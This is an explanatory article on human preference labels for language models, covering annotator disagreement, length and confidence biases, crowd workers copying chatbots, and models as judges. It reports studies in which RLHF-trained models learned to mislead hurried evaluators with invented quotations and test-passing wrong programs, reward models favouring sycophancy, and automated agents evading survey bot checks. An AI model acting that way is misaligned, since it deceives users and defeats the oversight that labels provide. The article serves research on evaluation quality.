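Most preference test sets have far more disagreement, which limits the score any model can reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write weighted criteria for each research question, which a second model used to score two reports on that question. Three experts, from a pool of 16, judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority choice became the label. Two experts agreed on 71.4%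 of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%. On the test set, scores based on the trained model's criteria matched the majority label for 65.7% of pairs.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. But that figure measures agreement between one expert and another, while the model's target was the majority of three. The ceiling for matching the majority could be different, depending on whether the experts disagreed because they made independent mistakes or because they were guessing on unclear pairs. The table shows both extremes.

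| Comparison | Occasional mistakes | Coin tosses on unclear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 71% | 71% |
| One expert with the majority of three others | 78% | 71% |
| A perfect model with one expert | 83% | 71% |
| A perfect model with the majority of three | 92% | 71% |

A model can therefore exceed the agreement between two people if some of their disagreement comes from individual mistakes, which the model needn't repeat. For these reports, the true ceiling is between 71% and 92%, and three labels per pair are too few to narrow that range.

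Lv and colleagues also attribute most of the model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, but this is doubtful. If the model guessed on the pairs that split the experts, it must have been wrong on about 23% of the pairs where all three agreed. Experts can agree on an ambiguous pair by chance, but even if they labeled every ambiguous pair by coin toss, this would explain only about 12 of those 23 points. Reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split pairs would settle the question.

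In HREF, Lyu and colleagues' best model-based judging method matched the most common answer of three annotators 69.4% of the time, above the human rate of 67.0%. The judge may simply be more consistent than a careful person, without understanding the task better. The researchers picked the best of several methods for each of the 11 kinds of instruction using the same 1,752 comparisons on which they reported the result, so some of the 2.4-point lead is probably luck. The best single method led by only 0.9 points.

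### Selecting pairs with a clear winner

Another way to deal with disagreement is to leave out the pairs that cause it. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a test of whether judge models can recognise the output that follows an instruction. LLMBar uses hand-selected pairs in which one output is objectively better. The career-advice pair could qualify, because only one output gives the five ideas the user asked for. When people agree on the answer, it is easier to tell when a judge model is wrong.

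The LLMBar paper acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out other qualities, such as factual correctness and avoiding toxic language. It also has no multi-turn conversations, and its hand-picked instructions don't reflect the mix that real users send. The selection removes pairs in which both outputs follow the instruction but differ in depth or tone. Such differences account for much of the disagreement among preference annotators.

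Testing a judge model only on pairs with a clear winner can raise its score substantially. Suppose 60% of real pairs have a clear winner, and the judge is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest. It would score 95% on a test with only clear pairs, but its accuracy in use would be 81%. The 95% is a valid result if the developer describes it as accuracy on clear pairs.

Lv and colleagues instead kept the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from comparing a strong report with a weak one. This probably lowered agreement, so their 71.4% agreement and LLMBar's results come from pairs of very different difficulty.

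### More items or more raters?

Test sets involve the same choice as training sets between new items and extra labels. If n items each have k labels, the uncertainty in a model's win rate follows from

variance = (V_items + V_raters/k)/n

V_items measures how much the preferred model varies from item to item, and V_raters measures how much people vary on the same item. Adding labels per item reduces only the V_raters term, while adding items reduces both terms.

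Suppose the budget is 3,000 labels, each label is right 84% of the time, and the new model wins 55% of votes.

| Design | Margin of error on the win rate | Majority labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 items, one label each | 1.8 points | 84% |
| 1,000 items, three labels each | 2.5 points | 93% |
| 600 items, five labels each | 3.0 points | 97% |

One label per item is best for finding out which of two models people prefer, but more labels are better when the answer to each item matters. A developer who wants to know how far a reward model is from perfect needs several labels per item, because a perfect model would score only 84% against the single labels but 97% against the majority of five.

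The number of workers also matters. If only three workers supply the 3,000 labels, each worker's taste affects a third of the result, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

HREF gives an idea of how many items are needed to compare models. Fewer than 2,000 items were enough to separate 90% of the pairs among 13 models, and the 430 public prompts separated 80%. A judge model supplied the labels. The 13 models ranged from very weak to strong, so two versions of the same model would be harder to separate.

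A compromise is to collect one or two labels on every item and five on a random subset. The full set then gives a precise win rate, and the subset shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

### When both answers are acceptable

When a test form requires one answer, a sensible model response can be counted as an error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where a rater selects a single option, with response sets, where a rater selects every reasonable option. In a response set for the question "Is this comment toxic?", a rater who could defend either answer selects both "yes" and "no".

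Forced choice hides whether raters disagree with each other or each consider both answers reasonable. Suppose 80 of 100 raters answer "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. The 80 may be sure it is harmless and the other 20 sure it is toxic. Or all 100 may consider both answers reasonable, and 80 pick "no" when they have to choose. The recorded votes are the same, but a company that wants to remove any comment most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

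The loss can also lead a developer to choose the wrong judge model. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, and on 40 of them people find either output acceptable but slightly prefer the shorter one.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 60 clear pairs | 0 | 10 |
| Choice on the 40 open pairs | Longer output | Shorter output |
| Agreement with forced choices | 60% | 90% |
| Choices that people find acceptable | 100% | 90% |

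Forced choice selects Judge 2, although only Judge 2 made real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect with five commercial language models rating toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. This is one task, and toxicity depends heavily on context, so the loss may be smaller where most items have one right answer.

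Guerdan and colleagues show mathematically how to recover response sets from forced choices, but the calculation requires knowing how people choose when several options seem reasonable, which forced choices alone don't reveal. For a preference test set, it is simpler to ask after each choice, "Would the other output also be acceptable?" The developer can then report how often a judge model picks the preferred output and how often it picks an unacceptable one.

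### A schedule for the three sets

The schedule below is for a project with a written standard, 65 qualified workers and prompts from many customers. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 500, from other customers | 1,000, from customers in neither of the other sets, at most two each |
| Annotators | 40 workers | 10 other workers | The remaining 15 workers and a trusted auditor |
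| Labels per item | One | Three | Two, and the auditor decides if they differ; five on a random 200 |
| Question about the other output | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guideline | Version 1.0, then 2.0, with affected labels redone | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0, fixed before labelling starts |
| Who may read the items | Everyone | Developers | Annotators and auditor only |

The work then follows this order:

1. Group the prompts by customer and remove near-duplicates. Assign whole groups to the three sets at random before anyone reads them.
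2. Qualify all 65 workers with the same test, then divide them at random.
3. Pilot the guideline on training prompts and collect the training labels. Revise the guideline if workers find gaps.
4. Fix version 2.0 and collect the validation labels. Ask five of the training workers to label 200 of the same items, so that the difference in the model's score shows how much it has learned about its annotators.
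5. Choose the final model on the validation set.
6. Collect the test labels without showing annotators or the auditor the model's choices, and score the model once.

If the developers then use the test result to change the model, they should treat those 1,000 items as validation data and draw a new test set from customers they haven't used.

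## How can annotators agree and still be wrong?

Suppose a user writes: "I sear steaks to seal in the juices. How hot should the pan be?" Output A agrees that searing seals meat, claims that it keeps in 30% more juice, and gives a temperature and four steps. Output B is two sentences long and says that searing adds flavour but doesn't seal anything, and that the pan should be very hot. All five workers choose A, which is longer, sounds more expert and agrees with the user. But B is right about searing, and the model made up the 30% figure in A.

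When annotators share a bias, they can agree on a wrong label, and checks that rely on agreement won't catch it. More votes won't change the label, a filter that removes disputed items will keep it, and a method that weights workers by estimated accuracy will rate any dissenter as less accurate. Agreement is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that repeated labelling gives the same result. It doesn't show that they are valid, meaning that they measure what the developer wants to measure.

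An agreement rate can't show how common such items are. Suppose 80 of 100 comparisons are ordinary, and each worker has a 90% chance of choosing the better output. The other 20 resemble the steak question, and each worker has an 80% chance of choosing the worse output. Two workers will agree on 79% of the comparisons, but each will be right on only 76%. If all 100 were equally easy and mistakes were independent, the same agreement rate would mean that each worker was right 88% of the time.

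### Length and layout

Workers can see which output is longer before they read either one. Longer outputs are often better because they have room for more useful detail, so choosing by length works often enough to become a habit. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers' ratings rose with length until the outputs became repetitive.

The bias may be small in the labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest, and finds that length alone poorly predicts which output people chose. Polite wording made almost no difference. But training can enlarge a small bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

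Length is hard to separate from quality. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time. Annotators chose the better output in only 66.9% of comparisons, so they weren't simply picking the longer one. The researchers then reversed which output was longer in 300 comparisons and brought back 12 annotators to judge them. They acknowledge that this doesn't isolate length bias, because a longer version may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting to a word count can change quality in other ways.

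The usual remedy is to compare outputs of similar length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which balancing length across all the training data weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer output. A developer can instead collect a few hundred length-matched pairs and use them to check whether a model is still preferred when its outputs are no longer than the alternatives.

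Layout may work similarly, since headings and lists make an answer look organised before anyone reads it. Annotators often disagree about format, partly from taste, but that doesn't show how often a neat layout leads annotators to miss a false claim. To test this, researchers could show one random group of workers the formatted outputs and another group the same words as plain text. If the groups choose different winners, layout affected the choice. Showing outputs as plain text is also a simple remedy, except where the user asked for a table or a list.

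### Confident tone

People tend to believe confident statements. Hosking and colleagues measured this by adding hidden instructions that made five models write cautiously or assertively. Prolific workers then marked factual errors in the outputs, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked about 60 outputs in each style themselves.

| Style of output | Factual errors, according to workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
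|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in outputs with no instruction about tone, and less than a tenth as many in assertive outputs. The researchers' samples are too small to show that assertive outputs contained more errors, but the gap between workers and researchers is much too large to be due to chance.

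These workers would have passed most quality checks. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, workers gave the lower rating to a planted off-topic output over 97% of the time. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which the researchers call good, but workers also agree when they all miss the same error.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The models are from 2023, so the specific error rates are outdated.

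### Agreement with the user

Workers may reward sycophancy, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief, because agreement seems kind or because they hold the same belief.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. Workers may not notice that agreement with the user influences them, since those who labeled HelpSteer2-Preference rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

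The same researchers also tested people. For 266 misconceptions, five crowd workers compared an output that endorsed the false belief with one that corrected and explained it. Workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was harder than ordinary annotation because the workers had no internet access and the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 candidates for its high reward score.

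Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preference labels, so the labels may not be the only cause. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the outputs.

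Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which labels matter. A reward model learns to favour agreement only from mixed pairs, in which one output endorses a false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the share of people who prefer the endorsement, the bias for a prompt is

bias = average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over its mixed pairs

Under simplifying assumptions, the reward model favours agreement when this average is above zero. Suppose 60% of people prefer the endorsement in each of nine pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth pair. The first nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09. One correction that almost everyone prefers can therefore outweigh nine mild preferences for agreement, which is a good reason to include clear, well-explained corrections in the data.

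The three researchers also used public reward models to score answers to prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Each prompt had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

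As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues suggest that the person who writes a prompt shouldn't judge the answers, because people who hold a misconception will favour answers that share it. They present this as a conjecture. A developer could test it by having both the writer and a stranger judge the same answers.

### What people skip when they read

Shared errors can also come from the way people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that 300 Prolific workers had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.25).

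Workers rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but often skipped words near the end, especially in the answer they rejected, so several workers may miss the same false claim in the last paragraph. They read almost the same proportion of words when they agreed (58%) as when they disagreed (57%). The researchers infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, but they measured only agreement, and people who skip the same sentences can easily agree. The researchers suggest asking questions about the end of each answer, which would encourage workers to finish reading.

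In 54% of trials, workers went back to a section they had left. They most often returned to the answer they eventually chose (38.4% of trials, versus 25.4% for the rejected one). Rereading was more common among workers who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Rereading may make people more careful, or people may return to confirm an easy choice. Requiring everyone to reread could therefore add time without improving the labels.

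The study found no bias towards the first or second answer. With almost 3,000 choices, an average bias of more than 2 or 3 percentage points would probably have shown up, although opposite habits in different workers could cancel out. Random order is still worth using because it takes no extra effort. It stops a worker's habit of favouring one side from helping one model, though it doesn't correct the habit itself.

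### Outputs that persuade without being right

All these biases matter more when a model trains on the labels, because it can learn to do whatever wins approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

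| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. Their arguments became more consistent and used invented or selective quotations that people found convincing. Their wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which take around 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

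When evaluators judged programs, one evaluator's judgements correlated more strongly with another's (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49).

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute what caused the change in the models. They found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, which left too little text to answer roughly 87% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. The original team replied that they left out the passage intentionally, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

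After the critics repaired one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers.

The original experiment is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept polished but false answers, though it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such answers. Developers can avoid the problem the critics found by giving the model, the reward model and the workers the text they need to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

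### Judgements beyond a worker's knowledge

More time doesn't help workers who lack the knowledge to recognise a good answer. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer showed that English teachers' ratings distinguished human-written stories from model-written ones, but Mechanical Turk workers' ratings didn't, even after strict screening. The workers did better when they saw both kinds of story side by side.

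*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites two studies, from 2010 and 2021, in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries didn't correlate with experts' ratings. Non-experts did better in OpenAI's 2020 project on Reddit summaries, but those were short summaries of everyday posts. A few hours of training can't give annotators the knowledge that doctors gain in medical school.

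*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. Asking for one overall preference has this weakness, whoever gives it. For medical questions, a project needs either qualified annotators or a task that non-experts can do, such as checking whether an answer matches a source that an expert has chosen.

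### The trade between reliability and validity

Guidelines can replace unreliable judgement with a stricter rule, such as "count the errors and choose the output with fewer". Nakamura and colleagues explain that a mechanical procedure, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but usually misses part of the concept, while broader judgement captures more of it but leaves more to the reader's interpretation.

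In the football example from HelpSteer3's guideline, workers who carefully applied the counting rule would all agree on the answer that names the wrong champion.

The next table compares two possible questions under these assumptions: workers apply the counting rule correctly 99% of the time, but the rule picks the better output in only 75% of pairs; workers who use their own judgement are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes.

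| Question | Two workers agree | One worker is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which output has fewer errors? | 98% | 75% | 75% |
| Which output would serve the user better? | 75% | 85% | 97% |

Extra votes remove random mistakes but can't fix a rule that measures the wrong thing. They help the broader question much less if workers share a bias, so that question isn't always the better choice. A compromise is to keep a rule but define it by consequences, for example "an error is serious if someone who acted on it could be hurt or would fail at the task". Before adopting such a rule, the developer can compare its results on 100 pairs with the choices of experts working without a time limit.

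### Checks that don't rely on agreement

The Prolific workers who missed most of the factual errors had been told to check, so instructions alone may not prevent confident errors. The form can require a check before workers choose by hiding the preference buttons until they have copied one important claim from each output, given a source for it and marked it true or false. Workers must be paid for the extra time, and the method may not work, so it should be tried first on outputs with known errors.

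Scoring correctness and style separately helps only partly. Hosking and colleagues showed workers some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet workers marked more factual errors in them, probably because a bad first impression affected every score. Overall scores also reflected errors more closely when people first checked for specific errors than when they had no list of errors. A project can use both findings by having one group judge correctness first and a different group judge style.

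Better tools don't automatically help either. Gooding and colleagues gave six trained annotators an interface that highlighted a chosen word wherever it appeared in an article and its summaries. Average kappa was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for the old interface, but the annotators also had a harder task and less practice with the new one. All six called the highlighting useful, though one never used it. The study measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether highlighting helped anyone find mistakes.

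An expert audit is the most direct test for shared errors, provided it includes items on which all the workers agreed. The audit can be small. If 4.3% of outputs contained factual errors, as the Prolific workers' marks implied, a check of 60 outputs would find two or three with errors, but the researchers found about 12.

Critiques from a language model could make such checking cheaper by pointing workers to doubtful claims. Wen and colleagues list critiques among the promising aids, but note that most studies haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Models can also share people's biases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. A critique should therefore quote the doubtful sentence and give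 a source that the worker can open, without saying which answer is better. To find out whether critiques help, a developer can give them to a random half of the workers on items with known errors, then compare how many errors each half catches and how many correct answers each half wrongly rejects.

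## Are the labels still human, and can language models replace the crowd?

Every check on workers assumes that a person chose the label, but a worker can paste a prompt and two outputs into a chatbot and click whichever one it recommends. Some developers openly use a language model instead of workers to label the data.

### How many workers use language models?

The best-known estimate of how much crowd work is machine-written comes from a small experiment in June 2023, reported in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts, and received 46 different summaries. They trained a classifier on summaries that workers had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote. The classifier gave 21 of the new summaries (46%) a probability above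 50% of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice of threshold. With sampling error, it runs from 20% to 61%.

Records of workers' typing supported the classifier's labels. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. Another 13 summaries contained pasted text but shared little wording with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of them machine-written.

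Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so workers may be less tempted to use one for other tasks. More recent evidence concerns AI agents, programs that can complete a whole task unaided. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026) gave the same survey to people in person and to participants on seven platforms. They used five tests that few people failed in person.

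| Participants | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Mechanical Turk, which has since closed according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs*, had the highest rate. Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of people tested in person. Some failures may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who consult a model and then answer for themselves, so the table is an imperfect guide to how many annotators get help.

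Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which shows that this is possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier cases in which apparent bots were people abroad with poor English answering surveys for money. Their labels would also be unreliable, but identity checks would stop them more easily than bot detection would.

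Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had observed workers using language models. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who use them, and it leaves out use that nobody noticed. Researchers who worry about the problem may also have been more likely to respond. Thirty-one of the 44 had taken precautions: 21 warned workers, 19 used attention checks and ten disabled copying and pasting. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

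### Copied choices are hard to detect

The researchers who had observed model use most often recognised it by the writing style or by unusually fast completion. A preference label, unlike a 100-word summary, has no writing style to recognise, and a worker who copies a model's answer can avoid finishing too fast by waiting before clicking.

Copied choices can also make the data look better. Suppose honest workers each agree with one another and with a certain model on 73% of comparisons, and the other workers copy that model's choices.

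| Workers who copy | Agreement between two workers | Items on which copiers decide a majority of three | Model's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0% | 73% |
| One in three | 76% | 26% | 82% |
| One in two | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| Two in three | 85% | 74% | 91% |

If a third of the workers copy the model's answers, agreement rises by only three points, which a developer could easily credit to a clearer guideline. But the model's answers alone determine about a quarter of the majority labels. If the developer later tests the same model as a judge, the model will seem much closer to human opinion than it is.

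The usual quality checks can favor workers who copy answers from a language model. A capable model gets easy gold items right and usually gives the same answer when an item is repeated. A method that estimates workers' accuracy from their agreement will give these workers extra weight because their answers match.

A developer could look for workers who match a model suspiciously often, but honest workers can have high match rates too. In Jin, Shen and colleagues' *TaP* (2025), a project on Chinese preference data, one of three human annotators agreed with one model on 90% of pairs. A worker with that agreement rate has about a 1 in 12 chance of matching the model on at least 39 of 40 items, compared with about 1 in 700 for a worker who normally agrees with it on 80%. A high match rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to justify rejecting someone's work.

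Gold items that models get wrong and careful people get right would be better evidence. They are hard to find, and they stop working when a newer model learns the answer.

### Which precautions work?

Warnings have some experimental support. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summary task. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries.

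| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle almost halved the estimate. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect by itself. The margins of error are mostly four to seven points, so small differences between cells mean little.

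Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model is a poor check. Only 11 of the 31 people who showed near-certain signs of using one admitted it. The direct request also had a drawback, because among the summaries that appeared human, those from workers who received it kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

These results are from July 2023, and some of the obstacles are less effective now that chatbots can read images and browser agents don't need to copy or paste. Disabling pasting also removes a useful clue. In the team's preceding Prolific study, the classifier flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had copied text but only 9% of the others. Pasting alone is weak evidence, however. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, and some of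 them may have had reasons other than using a chatbot.

Checking typing patterns was the most effective single test that Zhang and colleagues tried for detecting agents that complete the whole task. No one tested in person failed it, while every commercial agent given simple instructions did. The test doesn't work on a form with only buttons, but developers can ask workers to type a short reason for some items and record how they type it. Reviewers can also read the reasons.

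The tests work best while they are secret. An agent whose designer knew all of them was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes on a survey that people finished in 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. That running cost protects low-paying surveys better than expert labelling. At the $50 an hour that Outlier advertises for mathematicians, 8.2 minutes of work pays $6.83, so such an agent would already make a small profit.

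### Models compared with crowd workers

If workers copy a model's answers, a developer may as well use the model directly and save the wages. The strongest evidence for doing so comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who repeated 14 political-science text-sorting tasks with 13 models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers, all using the same written rules.

| Average alpha | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
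|---|---|---|
| Coders with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders, except the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less in both groups of tasks. The researchers conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models.

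The models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, the average model matched a coder on 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they didn't. So a model's answer that differs from one person's label is often a defensible reading.

Several features of the study may have favoured the models. The coders were trained in political science but did not practise these tasks or discuss difficult cases, and a team that did both would probably have agreed more. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help draft the written rules, then tested GPT-5.5 and two related models on them. Each task had only about 11 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts, half of which were chosen because the models disagreed.

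More importantly for preference labels, the tasks were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a passage was about taxes, and the rules defined what to look for. Choosing the better of two long answers requires an annotator to check facts, guess what the user wanted and weigh qualities that people value differently. A model that is good at the yes-or-no tasks may not be good at comparing answers.

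Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, add that matching human labels proves little if those labels are poor. They looked at SummEval, a set of human summary ratings that researchers often use to validate model judges. Its annotators rated five summaries side by side, each from 1 to 5. In later papers, models rated summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none. Given these differences, a high correlation doesn't show that the model and the people measured the same thing.

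### Why do models agree with each other so much?

To compare human and model preferences, Jin and colleagues had three PhD students and six models from 2024 or earlier choose between two answers to each of 300 Chinese prompts.

| Who agreed with whom | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77% to 80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74% to 90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90% to 96% | 93% |

Models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes, so their high agreement may not be the sign of reliability that the researchers take it to be. Part of the gap between the models' agreement and the students' also comes from the method. Each model scored four qualities of each answer twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged the scores. The students made one choice and could call a tie.

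A rough calculation can help separate accuracy from shared error. If every pair has a right answer, nobody calls a tie and all mistakes are independent, people who agree on 78% of pairs are right about 88% of the time, and models that agree on 93% are right about 96% of the time. A person and a model should then agree on about 85% of pairs. The observed rate of 83% is close to that. This sample therefore shows little sign of a large bias that models share with each other but not with people, though three annotators are too few to rule one out.

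The calculation can't detect a bias that people and models share, such as a preference for longer answers. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Jin and colleagues' selection method kept a GPT-4 answer for every prompt.

High agreement among models also limits the value of asking several of them. Models that make the same mistake can't correct each other the way people who make different mistakes can, and they will outvote the one person who notices the mistake.

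### Specialist judgement

Wang and colleagues chose human specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. They knew of no evidence on how well a model acting as a specialist judges preferences compared with a human specialist, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025.

The hiring argument is indirect, since a company may want specialists to write difficult questions or find new kinds of failure rather than to label. The other evidence is dated. GPT-4 scored 86% on RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels, but far stronger language models now exist.

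*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more recent test that better supports the argument. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals that a model had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence and where the scores differed by at least two points out of five. On the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. The team estimated that another researcher would match them 77% of the time.

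Before discussion and filtering, estimated human agreement was only 53%, so the experts had no settled view of many ordinary pairs. The models' poor results are more informative because the filtered pairs were ones where experts had a clear preference.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

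### When workers see a model's answer first

A common compromise is to have a model suggest a label and a person approve it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 Prolific workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, either in a list or already highlighted on the form.

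| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81% to 87%, depending on the format |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' majority labels (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose because the workers' labels moved closer to GPT-4's. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this, and neither did taking the majority label from five workers, since all five had seen the same suggestions.

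Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but they took longer, not less time. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions, so they were still reading.

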